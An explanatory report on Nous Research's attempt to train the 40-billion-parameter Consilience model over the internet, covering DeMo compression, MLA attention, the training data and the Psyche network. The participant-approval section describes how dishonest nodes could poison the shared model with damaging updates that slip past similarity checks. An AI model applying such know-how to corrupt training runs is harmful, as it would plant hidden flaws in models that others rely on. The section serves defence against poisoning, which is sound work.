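# Consilience: Nous Research's attempt to train a 40-billion-parameter model over the internet

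## Training a model over the internet before Consilience

In May 2025, the open-source AI lab Nous Research began training Consilience, a language model with about 40 billion parameters, on groups of GPUs in separate places that exchanged their results over the internet. Nous planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens of text, but outside evaluators estimated that the best-known saved copy had been trained on about 1.2 trillion, or 6% of the plan. Nous then turned to smaller experiments.

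### Pretraining and the bandwidth problem

A language model is a large mathematical function whose output depends on its parameters, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then computes a "loss", which is higher when the model gave the real next token a lower probability.

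Calculus is used to compute how fast the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. The resulting list of numbers, one per parameter, is called the gradient. An optimizer uses the gradient to update the parameters. Most optimizers keep a running total of recent gradients, called the momentum, so that one odd batch of text does not change the parameters too much. AdamW is the usual optimizer for language models. One pass through this whole process is called a step, and a large run takes many thousands of steps.

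The cost is easy to estimate. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and computing the gradient takes about twice as much work again. That makes six operations, so

compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

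No single GPU can do that in reasonable time, so developers divide the text among many. In the simplest arrangement, each node (one participant's machine or group of GPUs) holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own share of the batch. At every step, the nodes average their gradients before updating any parameters, which keeps the copies identical.

Home internet connections are too slow for nodes to exchange a large model's full gradient at every training step. The gradient of a 40-billion-parameter model is 160 GB at 32 bits per number. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed. At that speed, a node needs about six hours to send the gradient once. The same analysis estimates that a model like DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter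 V3 would take about 5,000 years to train over such connections.

Data centres avoid the problem with special cabling. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, put the fastest links between nodes at 3.2 terabits per second, which would move 160 GB in under half a second. Their own nodes sat in separate data centres, with connections of between 500 megabits and 4 gigabits per second. Those connections are much faster than a home connection, but a 160 GB gradient would still take between 5 and 43 minutes to send, while a step of computation in their run took about 23 seconds. Nodes on the internet therefore have to send much less data or send it much less often.

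### How DeMo cuts the traffic

Nous Research chose to send less. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, describe an algorithm whose name is short for Decoupled Momentum. Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle are cofounders of Nous, and their co-author Diederik Kingma was one of the inventors of Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW descends. At each step:

1. Each node computes a gradient G on its own text and adds it to its own momentum: M ← βM + G, with β just below 1 (0.999 in most of the experiments). The nodes do not average anything here, so their momenta drift apart. This is the decoupling.
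2. The node cuts M into chunks, usually 64 × 64 numbers, and applies the discrete cosine transform to each. The transform rewrites the 4,096 numbers as 4,096 amounts of fixed wave patterns. It loses nothing and can run backwards.
3. In each chunk the node picks the k components of largest size. The experiments tried values of k from 1 to 32.
4. The node works out what those components stand for and subtracts it from its own momentum. Everything it did not pick stays there.
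5. The nodes send each other the picked components, with their positions.
6. Every node combines what it has received, runs the transform backwards to get an approximate shared momentum M*, and updates the parameters: X ← X − η(sign(M*) + λX). Here η is the learning rate and λ a small pull towards zero. Because of the sign, each parameter moves up or down by the same amount, however large its entry in M*.

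A toy case with two nodes, chunks of four numbers and k = 1 shows what happens to the part that neither node sends. The first component is half the sum of the four numbers, and the third is half the difference between the outer pair's sum and the inner pair's. The second and fourth are zero here because the numbers are symmetric.

| | Node A | Node B |
|---|---|---|
| Local momentum | 5, 3, 3, 5 | −4, 6, 6, −4 |
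| After the transform | 8, 0, 2, 0 | 2, 0, −10, 0 |
| Component sent | 8, in first place | −10, in third place |
| What it stands for | 4, 4, 4, 4 | −5, 5, 5, −5 |
| Left in local momentum | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Added together, the two messages represent −1, 9, 9, −1. With a learning rate of 0.01, and ignoring λ, the four parameters change by +0.01, −0.01, −0.01 and +0.01. A full exchange would have given 1, 9, 9, 1, so the compressed version gets the two large entries right but gives the two small ones the wrong sign. The leftovers add up to 2, 0, 0, 2, which equals the error. They stay in the nodes' momenta, shrink slightly at each step, and are sent later if new gradients reinforce them.

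When Peng and colleagues left out the subtraction in step 4, nodes kept choosing the same components and training got worse. Subtracting only a fifth of what a node had sent worked better than subtracting all of it.

Nous often compares the transform to JPEG, which uses the same mathematics to shrink photographs. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* makes the comparison at length. It describes the procedure fairly well but probably doesn't explain why the procedure works. JPEG depends on photographs being smooth, so that a few slow waves carry most of the picture. In the DeMo experiments, a random rotation of the numbers did marginally better than the cosine transform, which the researchers kept because it takes less computation. The important property seems to be that each component affects every parameter in its chunk, not just a few, when the node reverses the transform.

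With DeMo at k = 16, each GPU training a model of about 1 billion parameters sent 55 MB per step, compared with 2,417 MB for AdamW, a 44-fold reduction. The DeMo model also did slightly better on a common test of sentence completion. Keeping 16 numbers out of 4,096 should reduce the data 256-fold. The actual reduction was probably smaller because the positions of those numbers must also be sent, and because the AdamW baseline works out at 16 bits per parameter, not 32. At the same settings, a 40-billion-parameter model would send roughly 1.9 GB per step, which would take about four minutes at 60 megabits per second instead of six hours. That is still too slow for a home connection, and Nous later compressed the messages further for its own network.

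The main comparison between DeMo and AdamW used recommended settings for AdamW. When the researchers tuned AdamW thoroughly on a 300-million-parameter model, DeMo did worse than AdamW for the same number of steps. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that DeMo causes "no noticeable slowdown in convergence". DeMo also requires every node to download the messages of all the others, so each node's download grows with the number of nodes. Peng and colleagues therefore present DeMo as a method for a small number of data centres, each acting as one large node.

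Google DeepMind had already tried having nodes communicate less often. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), each node trains alone with AdamW for around 500 steps. The nodes then share how much each parameter has changed, average these changes, and resume training from a common model. With eight nodes, the method used 500 times less communication than ordinary training and reached a slightly better result for the same computation, though the largest model had only 400 million parameters. DiLoCo's nodes therefore exchange full updates infrequently, whereas DeMo's exchange a small summary at every step. DiLoCo's quality falls as more nodes are added. Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. In the DeMo researchers' own comparison, with eight nodes and a 300-million-parameter model, DeMo performed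 better than DiLoCo at similar levels of compression.

### The runs of late 2024

Nous announced its results before it published its method. *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, August 2024) introduced DisTrO, the family of training algorithms that Nous builds on DeMo. The researchers trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 105 billion tokens with 32 GPUs, once conventionally and once with DisTrO. The DisTrO model ended with a slightly lower loss (2.373 against 2.449), and the data received per step fell from 74.4 GB to 86.8 MB, a factor of 857. The researchers admitted they did not fully understand why DisTrO worked.

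An 857-fold saving is just under three orders of magnitude, less than the "four to five orders of magnitude" claimed in the abstract. The 74.4 GB figure also appears to be based on every GPU receiving a complete gradient from each of the 31 others. Data centres normally sum gradients more efficiently, so that each GPU receives about two gradients' worth of data however many GPUs there are. Compared with that method, the saving in received data would be closer to 50-fold.

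In December 2024 Nous tried the method on a larger model, with 15 billion parameters. VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model* covered the run while it was under way. Nous streamed its progress live, with a map of sites in the United States and Europe. Oracle, Lambda Labs, Northern Data, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster supplied the hardware, which included Nvidia's H100, then among the best GPUs on the market. The run tested linking professional data centres and used no personal gaming PCs.

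Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, from January 2025, reports that the run passed 11,000 steps, that training went faster after Nous added nodes partway through, and that the failure of individual nodes had no effect. It also credits DisTrO with "the fastest convergence rate of any distributed training system", meaning that the loss falls faster than under any rival method. The announcement includes no comparison to support this, so the run is weak evidence of how DisTrO ranks, though it is decent evidence that DisTrO works at 15 billion parameters across real data centres.

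Prime Intellect, another start-up, finished its own run slightly earlier and documented it far better. It trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens between 10 October and 22 November 2024. Thirty contributors on three continents lent machines. The run began with 4 nodes of eight H100s each and grew to a peak of 14 nodes, or 112 GPUs.

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo. Its nodes trained for 100 steps between exchanges, a cautious choice, which took about 38 minutes. They then sent their changes at 8 bits per number instead of 32, which together with the rarer exchanges cut traffic 400-fold. Jaghouar and colleagues measured how distance affected training. With all nodes in the United States, an exchange typically took 103 seconds, and the GPUs spent 96% of their time computing. With nodes in America, Europe and Asia, an exchange took 469 seconds, and the GPUs' share of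 time spent computing fell to 83%.

Nodes joining or leaving could interrupt training. The team paused training for 30 to 60 minutes whenever a new node downloaded the model, because letting new nodes start without a pause had caused small jumps in the loss. When 4 of 12 nodes dropped out at once, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

By the end of 2024, two small companies had trained models of 10 to 15 billion parameters across continents, using different methods. Both used data-centre GPUs from known partners and sponsors.

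### Why Nous Research wanted this

Nous began in 2022 as a group of volunteers who met online. It became known for Hermes, a series of models built by further training other companies' open models, chiefly Meta's Llama. Nous therefore depended on Meta to keep releasing new models. "What if we don't get Llama 4?" Quesnelle asked in Peng, Quesnelle and Midha (2024), *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models*, a podcast from the venture firm a16z. Closed companies would keep improving, and Nous did not have the 20,000 H100s it would need to build a replacement. It did have a community of enthusiasts with GPUs, connected only by the internet.

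In an interview, *Jeffrey Quesnelle on Nous Research, large language models, and the human mind* (2025), Quesnelle argued that open developers lacked GPUs and a way to coordinate them, but not text, since anyone can collect it from the internet. Nous also says that a great deal of hardware around the world sits idle, and that its owners might lend it to a training run if they could withdraw it whenever they found a better-paying job for it.

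Nous Research also makes a political argument that if only large corporations can afford to train models, the models will almost certainly follow "a closed entity's vision for 'alignment'". Alignment is the work of making an AI system act on the right goals and values. Quesnelle argues that AI is matrix multiplication and nobody can ban arithmetic, so either one group will control AI or everyone will have it. In his view, trusting one group means trusting the character of a person who may be replaced, or who may not be good in the first place. He directed this criticism particularly at Anthropic's chief executive, whom he accused of calling AI so dangerous that only his own company should build it. Quesnelle would rather give everyone equal access and hold people responsible for what their AI does, as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite.

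The claim that nobody can control the technology is the argument's weak point. Arithmetic is free, but tens of thousands of GPUs are physical, expensive and scarce, and that scarcity is why Nous needed distributed training. Quesnelle said he was undecided about AI that outperforms people at everything, a case where a rule about dog bites would not help much. He added that he would worry more if he were not a devout Catholic.

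Nous Research announced Psyche in January 2025 as an open system in which owners of different GPUs, from gaming cards to H100s, would train models together with DisTrO. Solana, a public blockchain, would coordinate them. A blockchain is a shared record that many independent computers keep in agreement without a central owner, and Quesnelle saw it as a ready-made way to coordinate strangers without a central server. The first version would be open only to providers that Nous had approved, and a later one would let anyone with the hardware join.

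Schwartz (2025), in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*, reported that Nous raised $50 million in April, almost entirely from Paradigm, a large cryptocurrency investor. Nous had raised about $20 million in earlier rounds. An unnamed source told Schwartz that the deal valued Nous's cryptocurrency tokens at $1 billion, though Nous had not yet decided whether to issue any. Nous had a staff of about 20 and planned to spend much of the money on computing power.

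Cofounder Karan Malhotra described the team as "crypto native" but told Schwartz that they had hesitated to add a blockchain until their work on distributed training gave them a use for one. He conceded that AI researchers distrusted crypto because it leaves "a lot of room for grift". The team went ahead, he said, because payment would draw in idle GPUs more reliably than appeals for donations, and because a blockchain's tolerance of faulty participants would protect a training run from people who sent back bad data.

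The payment argument is plausible. The protection argument is weaker, because a blockchain can get computers to agree on who sent what, but that agreement doesn't show whether an update came from honest training. Schwartz noted that it was an open question whether Nous could fully prevent such poisoning and stay as efficient as a single data centre. When Nous announced Consilience the following month, it still called finding a practical way to check participants' work an open problem.

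## The model and the data that Nous Research planned in May 2025

Nous Research announced Consilience as the first training run on Psyche. The 20 trillion tokens of training text would come from web pages and computer code. The model would use the attention mechanism from V3, a model by the Chinese lab DeepSeek. This mechanism relates each token to earlier ones. Unlike V3, Consilience would be dense, meaning that it would use every parameter for every token.

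Nous does not seem to have discussed the plan much in public beforehand. The *Psyche Network Training Runs* section of the company's forum lists a thread from 17 March 2025 titled "Psyche's Next Training Run", with 208 views and no replies.

### Why 40 billion parameters

The full plan required 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 80 times as much as INTELLECT-1. Nous had just raised $50 million and could probably afford it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a figure of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens for a model that needs about as much computation per token as Consilience. At that rate, 20 trillion tokens would take 3.6 million GPU-hours, or $7.2 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Nous would probably have needed more, because DeepSeek had 2,048 GPUs in one cluster and sped them up with 8-bit arithmetic.

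Forty billion parameters is small for that much compute. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, treat 28 billion tokens as roughly the most efficient amount of training data for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, or about 16 tokens per parameter. Nous planned 500 tokens per parameter. If its only aim had been the best model for its compute, the ratio in that paper would have favoured more than 200 billion parameters and fewer than 4 trillion tokens. But training happens only once, and a smaller model needs less compute every time someone runs it.

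Nous Research wanted people to be able to run Consilience themselves. The company said that one HGX or DGX server (an Nvidia machine that usually has eight GPUs) could train the model, and that an RTX 3090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, could run it. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the company later called a 36-billion-parameter model a "sweet spot" for the same reason.

Both claims are true under certain conditions. During training, GPUs typically store each parameter twice (at 16 bits for calculation and 32 bits for accurate updates), plus its gradient at 16 bits and its momentum at 32. This takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 480 GB for Consilience. Eight H100s have 640 GB in total, which leaves 160 GB for intermediate results. Unlike AdamW, DeMo doesn't keep a running average of squared gradients, which would take another 4 bytes per parameter and fill the remaining 160 GB.

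One server could therefore hold the model and take part in the run as a node, but at DeepSeek's rate its eight GPUs would need about 50 years to pretrain the model alone.

The claim about the 3090 depends on compression. The finished model takes up 80 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 40 GB at 8 bits. It fits on the card only at about 4 bits, or 20 GB, and rounding the parameters that coarsely usually makes a model somewhat less accurate. The card's remaining 4 GB has to hold the results the model stores as it processes text, whose size depends on the attention mechanism.

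### Multi-head latent attention

In an attention layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens. The better an earlier token's key matches, the more of that token's value the model adds to its representation of the current token. Each layer has many "heads", which do this in parallel with different parameters.

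When the model writes text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with every token, and the GPU has to read all of it to produce the next token.

Meta's Llama models shrink the cache with grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several heads share one key and one value. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the keys and values instead. For each token, with h as the input to the layer:

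1. The model multiplies h by a matrix to get a short vector, c = Wh. In V3, c has 512 numbers.
2. Each head i expands c into its own key and value with its own matrices: kᵢ = Aᵢc and vᵢ = Bᵢc.
3. The model computes one more key from h, with 64 numbers, which carries the token's position. All heads share it.
4. The cache stores only c and the positional key, 576 numbers in total.

The model can generate text without rebuilding the full keys. The match between a query q and a key is q·(Aᵢc), which equals (Aᵢᵀq)·c, so the model can transform the query once and compare it with every stored c. This would fail if the main keys encoded position. The usual method, rotary embedding, rotates each key by an angle that depends on the token's place in the text, so the model would need a different transformed query for every stored token. DeepSeek therefore put the position in a separate small key.

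V3 has 61 layers and stores each number in 2 bytes, so its cache takes 576 × 61 × 2 bytes, or about 70 KB, per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares this with 328 KB for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B, which both use GQA. Nous did not say how many layers Consilience has, but with a cache like V3's, the spare 4 GB on a 3090 would hold about 57,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 for a cache like Qwen's.

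Nous's account of MLA is less reliable. It wrote that MLA "creates a hierarchy of attention mechanisms" at different levels of abstraction, but DeepSeek's equations contain no hierarchy; each layer compresses the input and expands it again. Nous also wrote that MLA has smaller matrices, which leaves room for more or wider layers. That is true compared with ordinary attention, although *Compressed Convolutional Attention* (2025) points out that the expansion matrices add back a significant number of parameters. The claim is doubtful compared with GQA.

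Nous's boldest claim was that recent research had proved MLA "strictly more expressive" than GQA, meaning that MLA can compute everything GQA can, and more. Nous didn't name the research, but the claim matches a theorem in *TransMLA* (Meng, Yao and Zhang, 2025). In GQA, all heads in a group use the same key. A model can produce those identical keys by repeating columns in the matrix that computes them. Because the repeated columns add no information, the matrix can be split into one that compresses the input to no more numbers than GQA would cache and another that expands those numbers into the keys. Any GQA model is therefore also an MLA model with the same size of cache. Some MLA models have no GQA equivalent with the same size of cache, because MLA can give each head in a group a different key.

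This proof assumes equal caches. With no limit on the cache, a GQA model could copy the MLA model by giving every head its own key and value. A bigger problem for Nous is that Meng and colleagues left out rotary embeddings, which both V3 and Llama use, so the theorem doesn't cover the models Nous was comparing. According to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), exact conversion from GQA to MLA is impossible once a model has rotary embeddings.

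Greater expressiveness also doesn't guarantee that a model learns better. Meng and colleagues converted Qwen models to MLA and trained them further, and the converted models beat the originals, especially on maths and code. But when the researchers set up the extra parameters in a simpler way, the converted model scored 82.11% on school maths problems, only slightly above the original's 81.96%.

Later comparisons are mixed but slightly favour MLA. For *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2.9 billion parameters from scratch. MLA reached a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 14.14 for GQA. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. MLA also answered 58.75% of common-sense questions correctly, compared with 57.89% for GQA.

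*GLM-5* (2026), by a team from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports, however, that an MLA model caching 576 numbers per layer did worse than a GQA model caching 2,048. The gap closed only when the team changed how its optimizer, Muon, updated MLA's expansion matrices. Nous used a different optimizer, but it was also combining MLA with an unusual training method.

Nous may have tested the pairing on a small scale. The Psyche Foundation, a non-profit that publishes the run's checkpoints, also lists a 3-billion-parameter Consilience starting model from March 2025 and a Llama-style one with GQA from April, but no results for either. The good reason to choose MLA was its small cache, which suits a model meant to run on small GPUs.

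### Why a dense model

V3 is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers divide a large block of parameters into many smaller "experts", and the model uses only the few best suited to each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them per token. Zhao and colleagues put its training compute at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the dense Llama 3.1 405B.

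Consilience would need about 240 billion operations per token, roughly as many as V3, but would have one seventeenth of the parameters. On computation alone, this looks like a poor choice. Zhao and colleagues argue that mixtures of experts match or beat dense models that need far more computation.

Nous didn't explain why it chose not to use a mixture of experts, but memory is a likely reason. A mixture of experts saves computation, whereas a network of separate machines is mainly short of memory and bandwidth. Every Psyche node holds a full copy of the model. At 12 bytes per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek V3 would fill about 100 H100s, so only large data centres could take part. Nodes would also have to exchange updates for up to 17 times as many parameters for the same amount of computation. Even at 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size would need 14 RTX 3090s to run.

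### The training data

Nous combined three public datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Planned tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | English web pages | 14 trillion | 74% |
| FineWeb-2 | Web pages in other languages | 4 trillion | 21% |
| The Stack v2 | Computer code | 1 trillion (about 0.2 trillion, repeated) | 5% |

These add up to 19 trillion tokens, not 20. Rounding could explain some of the difference. Otherwise, the run would have had to reuse about a trillion tokens.

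FineWeb comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that began in 2007. Penedo and colleagues, at the AI company Hugging Face, took 96 snapshots from it and extracted the main text of each page. They dropped adult sites with a blocklist, kept pages that a classifier identified as English, and removed repetitive or low-quality pages, which left 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot cut the total to 20 trillion, and further rules, such as dropping pages that contain a curly bracket, cut it to 15 trillion. Nous may have counted 14 trillion because it used a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

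Much of this text is still repeated, because the same page often appears in several snapshots. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all snapshots, only 4 trillion tokens remained, and a model trained on them was hardly better than one trained with the duplicates. In one old snapshot, the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the text they had removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords. They therefore kept the duplicates between snapshots. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) estimates that a 5.4-trillion-token selection from FineWeb contains only 1.1 trillion tokens of distinct text. If the rest is similar, Nous's 14 trillion tokens contained about 3 trillion distinct ones.

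FineWeb-2 starts from the 60% of documents that FineWeb's English filter rejected. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, sorted these into more than 1,000 languages and set a separate confidence threshold for each. They removed near-duplicates within each language, adapted the quality rules to that language, and then repeated some documents based on their quality and how many copies the crawl had contained. The result was 5 billion documents. Nous left out "some less common languages" but did not list them.

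The Stack v2 draws mainly on Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) explains that the dataset includes files with permissive licences and files with no licence, whereas the first version had only permissively licensed code. Developers can ask for their code to be removed. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) puts the full dataset at about 900 billion tokens, so Nous took less than a quarter of it. Nous planned to use each file about five times.

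### A base model without annealing

Nous said it chose these broad datasets over specialised ones that mainly raise test scores because it wanted a true base model, "representative of the entirety of the creative output of humanity". A base model continues whatever text it receives, in the same style. It has not been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation, and other developers can tune it as they like.

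Nous also planned to release the model first without annealing, and then in an annealed version. Annealing is a short last stage of pretraining on selected high-quality data while the learning rate falls. Nous accepted that annealing raises test scores and makes a base model easier to use, but worried that it might limit "creativity and interesting behaviors".

Arcee, another lab that makes open models, has since done something similar by releasing "true base models" trained without instruction data or learning-rate annealing. Interconnects' *arcee ai goes all in on open models* counts this among the "great things" the company has done.

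The drawback is lower test scores. The FineWeb team also made FineWeb-Edu, which contains only pages that a classifier rated as educational. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), the classifier learned from ratings by a Llama 3 model and kept 1.3 trillion tokens. Models trained on this selection did "dramatically better" on MMLU and ARC, two collections of exam questions. The GLM-5 team likewise used classifiers to find high-quality web pages. Nous later turned to filtered data, including FineWeb-Edu.

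FineWeb is also less independent of benchmarks than Nous implied. Penedo and colleagues chose its processing steps by training more than 70 small models and comparing them on eight tests, including MMLU and ARC. They adopted the curly-bracket rule and several others because an older dataset with those rules did better on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion. Nous still got data less heavily filtered for test scores by choosing FineWeb over FineWeb-Edu, which discards more than 90% of FineWeb, probably including most of its fiction and casual conversation.

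A web crawl is also a selective sample of human creativity. English made up 78% of the web text in Nous's mix, though only about 40% of the crawled documents were in English. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and most were missing from the data even before Nous removed some. Unlike the developers of several earlier models, Nous added no separate collection of books or research papers.

Nous offered no evidence that annealing makes a model less creative. Releasing both versions would have been a good way to find out, because they would have shared almost all of their training.

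## How the run worked on Psyche, how far it got and how it ended

Training began in May 2025 on Psyche's testnet, a trial version of the network. A program on the Solana blockchain, called the coordinator, kept the official state of the run. The nodes held and trained the model, and a data provider (a server, or each node's own disk) supplied the text.

### One epoch on the network

Psyche divides a run into epochs. In most machine learning an epoch is one pass through all the data, but here it is a block of steps, for example 500. Nodes join and leave between epochs, so an owner can withdraw a GPU without disrupting the run. Nous Research describes an epoch as follows:

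1. The coordinator waits until enough nodes have connected.
2. During warmup, each node downloads the latest checkpoint. It can get this from the model-hosting site Hugging Face, or from the other nodes, asking different nodes for different layers. If too many nodes disconnect, the coordinator goes back to waiting.
3. The coordinator issues a random seed, which determines the text each node trains on and which nodes act as witnesses.
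4. Each node trains on its text and tells the others that it has a compressed update ready. The message includes a hash, a short code calculated from the update's contents, which the other nodes use to download the right file.
5. The witnesses, which also train, report to the coordinator which updates have arrived.
6. If enough witnesses report, the next step begins.
7. When the epoch ends, or when too few nodes or witnesses remain, some of the nodes save a checkpoint, upload it to Hugging Face and send its address to the coordinator.

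The blockchain carries only small records, such as the list of participants, the seed and the witnesses' reports. The updates travel between nodes over Iroh, a networking system that identifies each machine by a cryptographic key, so a connection can continue when a machine's internet address changes. Iroh connects two machines directly about 90% of the time, even behind firewalls, and otherwise uses a relay. In Nous's design, each node applies the updates to its own copy of the model, though Galaxy Research, the research arm of a cryptocurrency firm, describes the coordinator as applying them to a global model.

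Nodes can also fail in the middle of an epoch. A node alerts the coordinator when it stops receiving data from another node. After enough alerts, the coordinator removes the unresponsive node, and the others train on its text.

The witnesses compress their reports with Bloom filters, which are rows of bits that all start at 0. To add an update, a witness runs several hash functions on it, and each one picks a bit to set to 1. Suppose update A sets bits 2 and 5, and update B sets bits 5 and 7. An update that would set bits 3 and 5 is certainly missing, because bit 3 is still 0. But an update that would set bits 2 and 7 looks present even if it never arrived. Nous accepted occasional errors of this kind because the filters are so small.

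A Bloom filter can show that an update probably arrived, and the hash proves that the file hasn't changed since the node announced it. Neither shows that the node computed the update honestly, although Galaxy Research writes that the hash proves "the work was done correctly".

### Two changes to DeMo

Nous made two changes to DeMo for Psyche. The first lets nodes train while they communicate. In the original algorithm, a node has to wait for everyone's updates before it starts the next step. A Psyche node starts the next step immediately and downloads the updates in the meantime:

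| Step | Update applied first | Update computed | Update exchanged meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | none |
| 1 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The drawback is that each node works with a slightly outdated model. It computes update 3, for example, before it has applied update 2. Parameters change very little in one step, so the harm is probably small, but Nous gave no measurement of it.

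Nous also argued that communication would matter less as models grew, because the updates grow more slowly than the model. That doesn't follow from DeMo as published. If the chunk size and the number of components per chunk stay fixed, the update and the computation for a given amount of text both grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Communication would matter less in a larger model only if each node processed more text per step or sent fewer components per chunk.

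A later run on Psyche, which trained a 36-billion-parameter model on 24 nodes, provides better evidence that the overlap works in practice. According to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, that run fully overlapped its communication with training.

The second change shrinks the updates. A DeMo node sends the size, sign and position of each component it picks, whereas a Psyche node can leave out the size. In the toy example from the first section, node A sent 8 in the first position and node B sent −10 in the third. They would now send +1 and −1. Once decoded, these add up to 0, 1, 1, 0, compared with −1, 9, 9, −1 when the sizes were included. The middle two parameters still move in the same direction as before, but the outer two now stay where they are.

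Nous found that the sizes carry "practically no additional useful information". This is less surprising given that DeMo already discards the size of the combined momentum when it updates the parameters. Sizes can still matter when nodes disagree. If one node has +8 in a position and another has −1, the signs cancel, even though the values sum to +7.

This made updates more than three times smaller. The saving isn't larger because nodes still send each number's position in its chunk of 4,096, which takes 12 bits, while its sign takes only one. At the DeMo paper's settings, an update for a 40-billion-parameter model would shrink from about 1.9 GB to about 0.6 GB, which would take roughly a minute and a half to upload at 60 megabits per second. Each node must also download every other node's update, so a home connection would probably still be too slow.

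It is unclear whether Consilience used this second change, which the organiser of each Psyche run switches on or off with a setting called quantize_1bit. Nous's description of Consilience doesn't give the setting's value. It was probably on, because in *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, LambdaClass, an engineering company that helped to build Psyche, describes sending only signs as simply how DisTrO works.

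### Why Nous had to approve participants

A dishonest participant could send random numbers instead of training, or send updates designed to damage the model. Nous planned to detect this by having a second node repeat the work and comparing the results, but two honest nodes never produce exactly the same update.

One reason is rounding. Computers store decimal numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes out as 0, because the 1 is lost when the first sum is rounded. If the computer does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. GPUs add billions of numbers in varying orders, and the differences build up.

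DisTrO adds a second reason why a node and its checker may get different results even if both are honest. Nous says that the copies of the model on different nodes vary slightly, and that what a node sends depends partly on its own copy. Differences in momentum probably matter more. A node picks components from the momentum it has built up over many earlier steps. A checker that repeats only the latest step starts with different momentum, so it may pick different components.

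Nous therefore wanted to measure how similar two updates are, and to accept any that fall within the normal range for honest nodes. It proposed three measures:

- **The Jaccard index** is the number of components that both nodes picked, divided by the number that at least one of them picked. If each node picks 16 and they share 12, the index is 12/20, or 0.6.
- **Manhattan distance** adds up the sizes of the differences between the two sets of values.
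- **Hamming distance** counts the positions where the two updates differ.

Nous expected each measure to cover the others' weaknesses. Part of its reasoning, that an attacker could make differences cancel out in the Manhattan distance, is mistaken because that measure ignores their signs. The harder problem is where to set the limit. The network rejects honest nodes if the limit is too strict, but a loose one lets an attacker push the model slightly in the same direction at every step without exceeding it. Nous said it would take experiments to find out how much damage this could do.

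Until Nous had a working check, the network had to rely on the screening of participants that Nous Research had announced in January.

The start-up Covenant AI has since run a large open network with a different kind of check. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens with at least 70 participants, who needed no approval to join. A validator applies a participant's update to the model and tests whether the loss falls, both on the text it assigned to that participant and on other text. If the update helps more on the other text, the participant has probably copied someone else's work and gets a negative score.

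This avoids the problem of honest nodes disagreeing, because it tests whether an update is useful without comparing it to a second copy. It would be harder to use on Psyche, where nodes exchange updates at every step. Covenant's participants trained for 20 minutes between exchanges, which left time for scoring. The test is also incomplete, because an update could lower the loss on a small sample of text and still teach the model something harmful that the sample doesn't reveal.

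### Who could take part

Nous named the companies that lent GPUs for its 15-billion-parameter run in 2024, but it doesn't seem to have named those behind Consilience.

The minimum contribution was apparently 64 H100s. The evidence is a complaint in a May 2025 thread on Nous's forum, *Mining Pool Contributions*, where a user writes that "64+ H100 it is a lot". Galaxy Research puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 or more, so 64 would cost at least $1.9 million. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $3,000 a day.

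This is very different from LambdaClass's description of Psyche as a system that people could contribute to with idle gaming PCs. However, a high minimum suits DeMo, which works best with a few large nodes. One eight-GPU server had enough memory to train Consilience but would have fallen far short of the minimum.

People without a data centre could join a "mining pool", which in cryptocurrency usually means a group whose members combine resources and share the rewards. Psyche's pool had a limit, and at least one user in the thread had missed the chance to join. Nobody there explained what members contributed, but it was probably money, since a project short of computing power would have little reason to limit how much of it people donated. Other users expected Nous to lower the hardware requirements later, but in October 2025 someone building a PC around an RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card,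 was still asking on Nous Research's forum about their chances of contributing.

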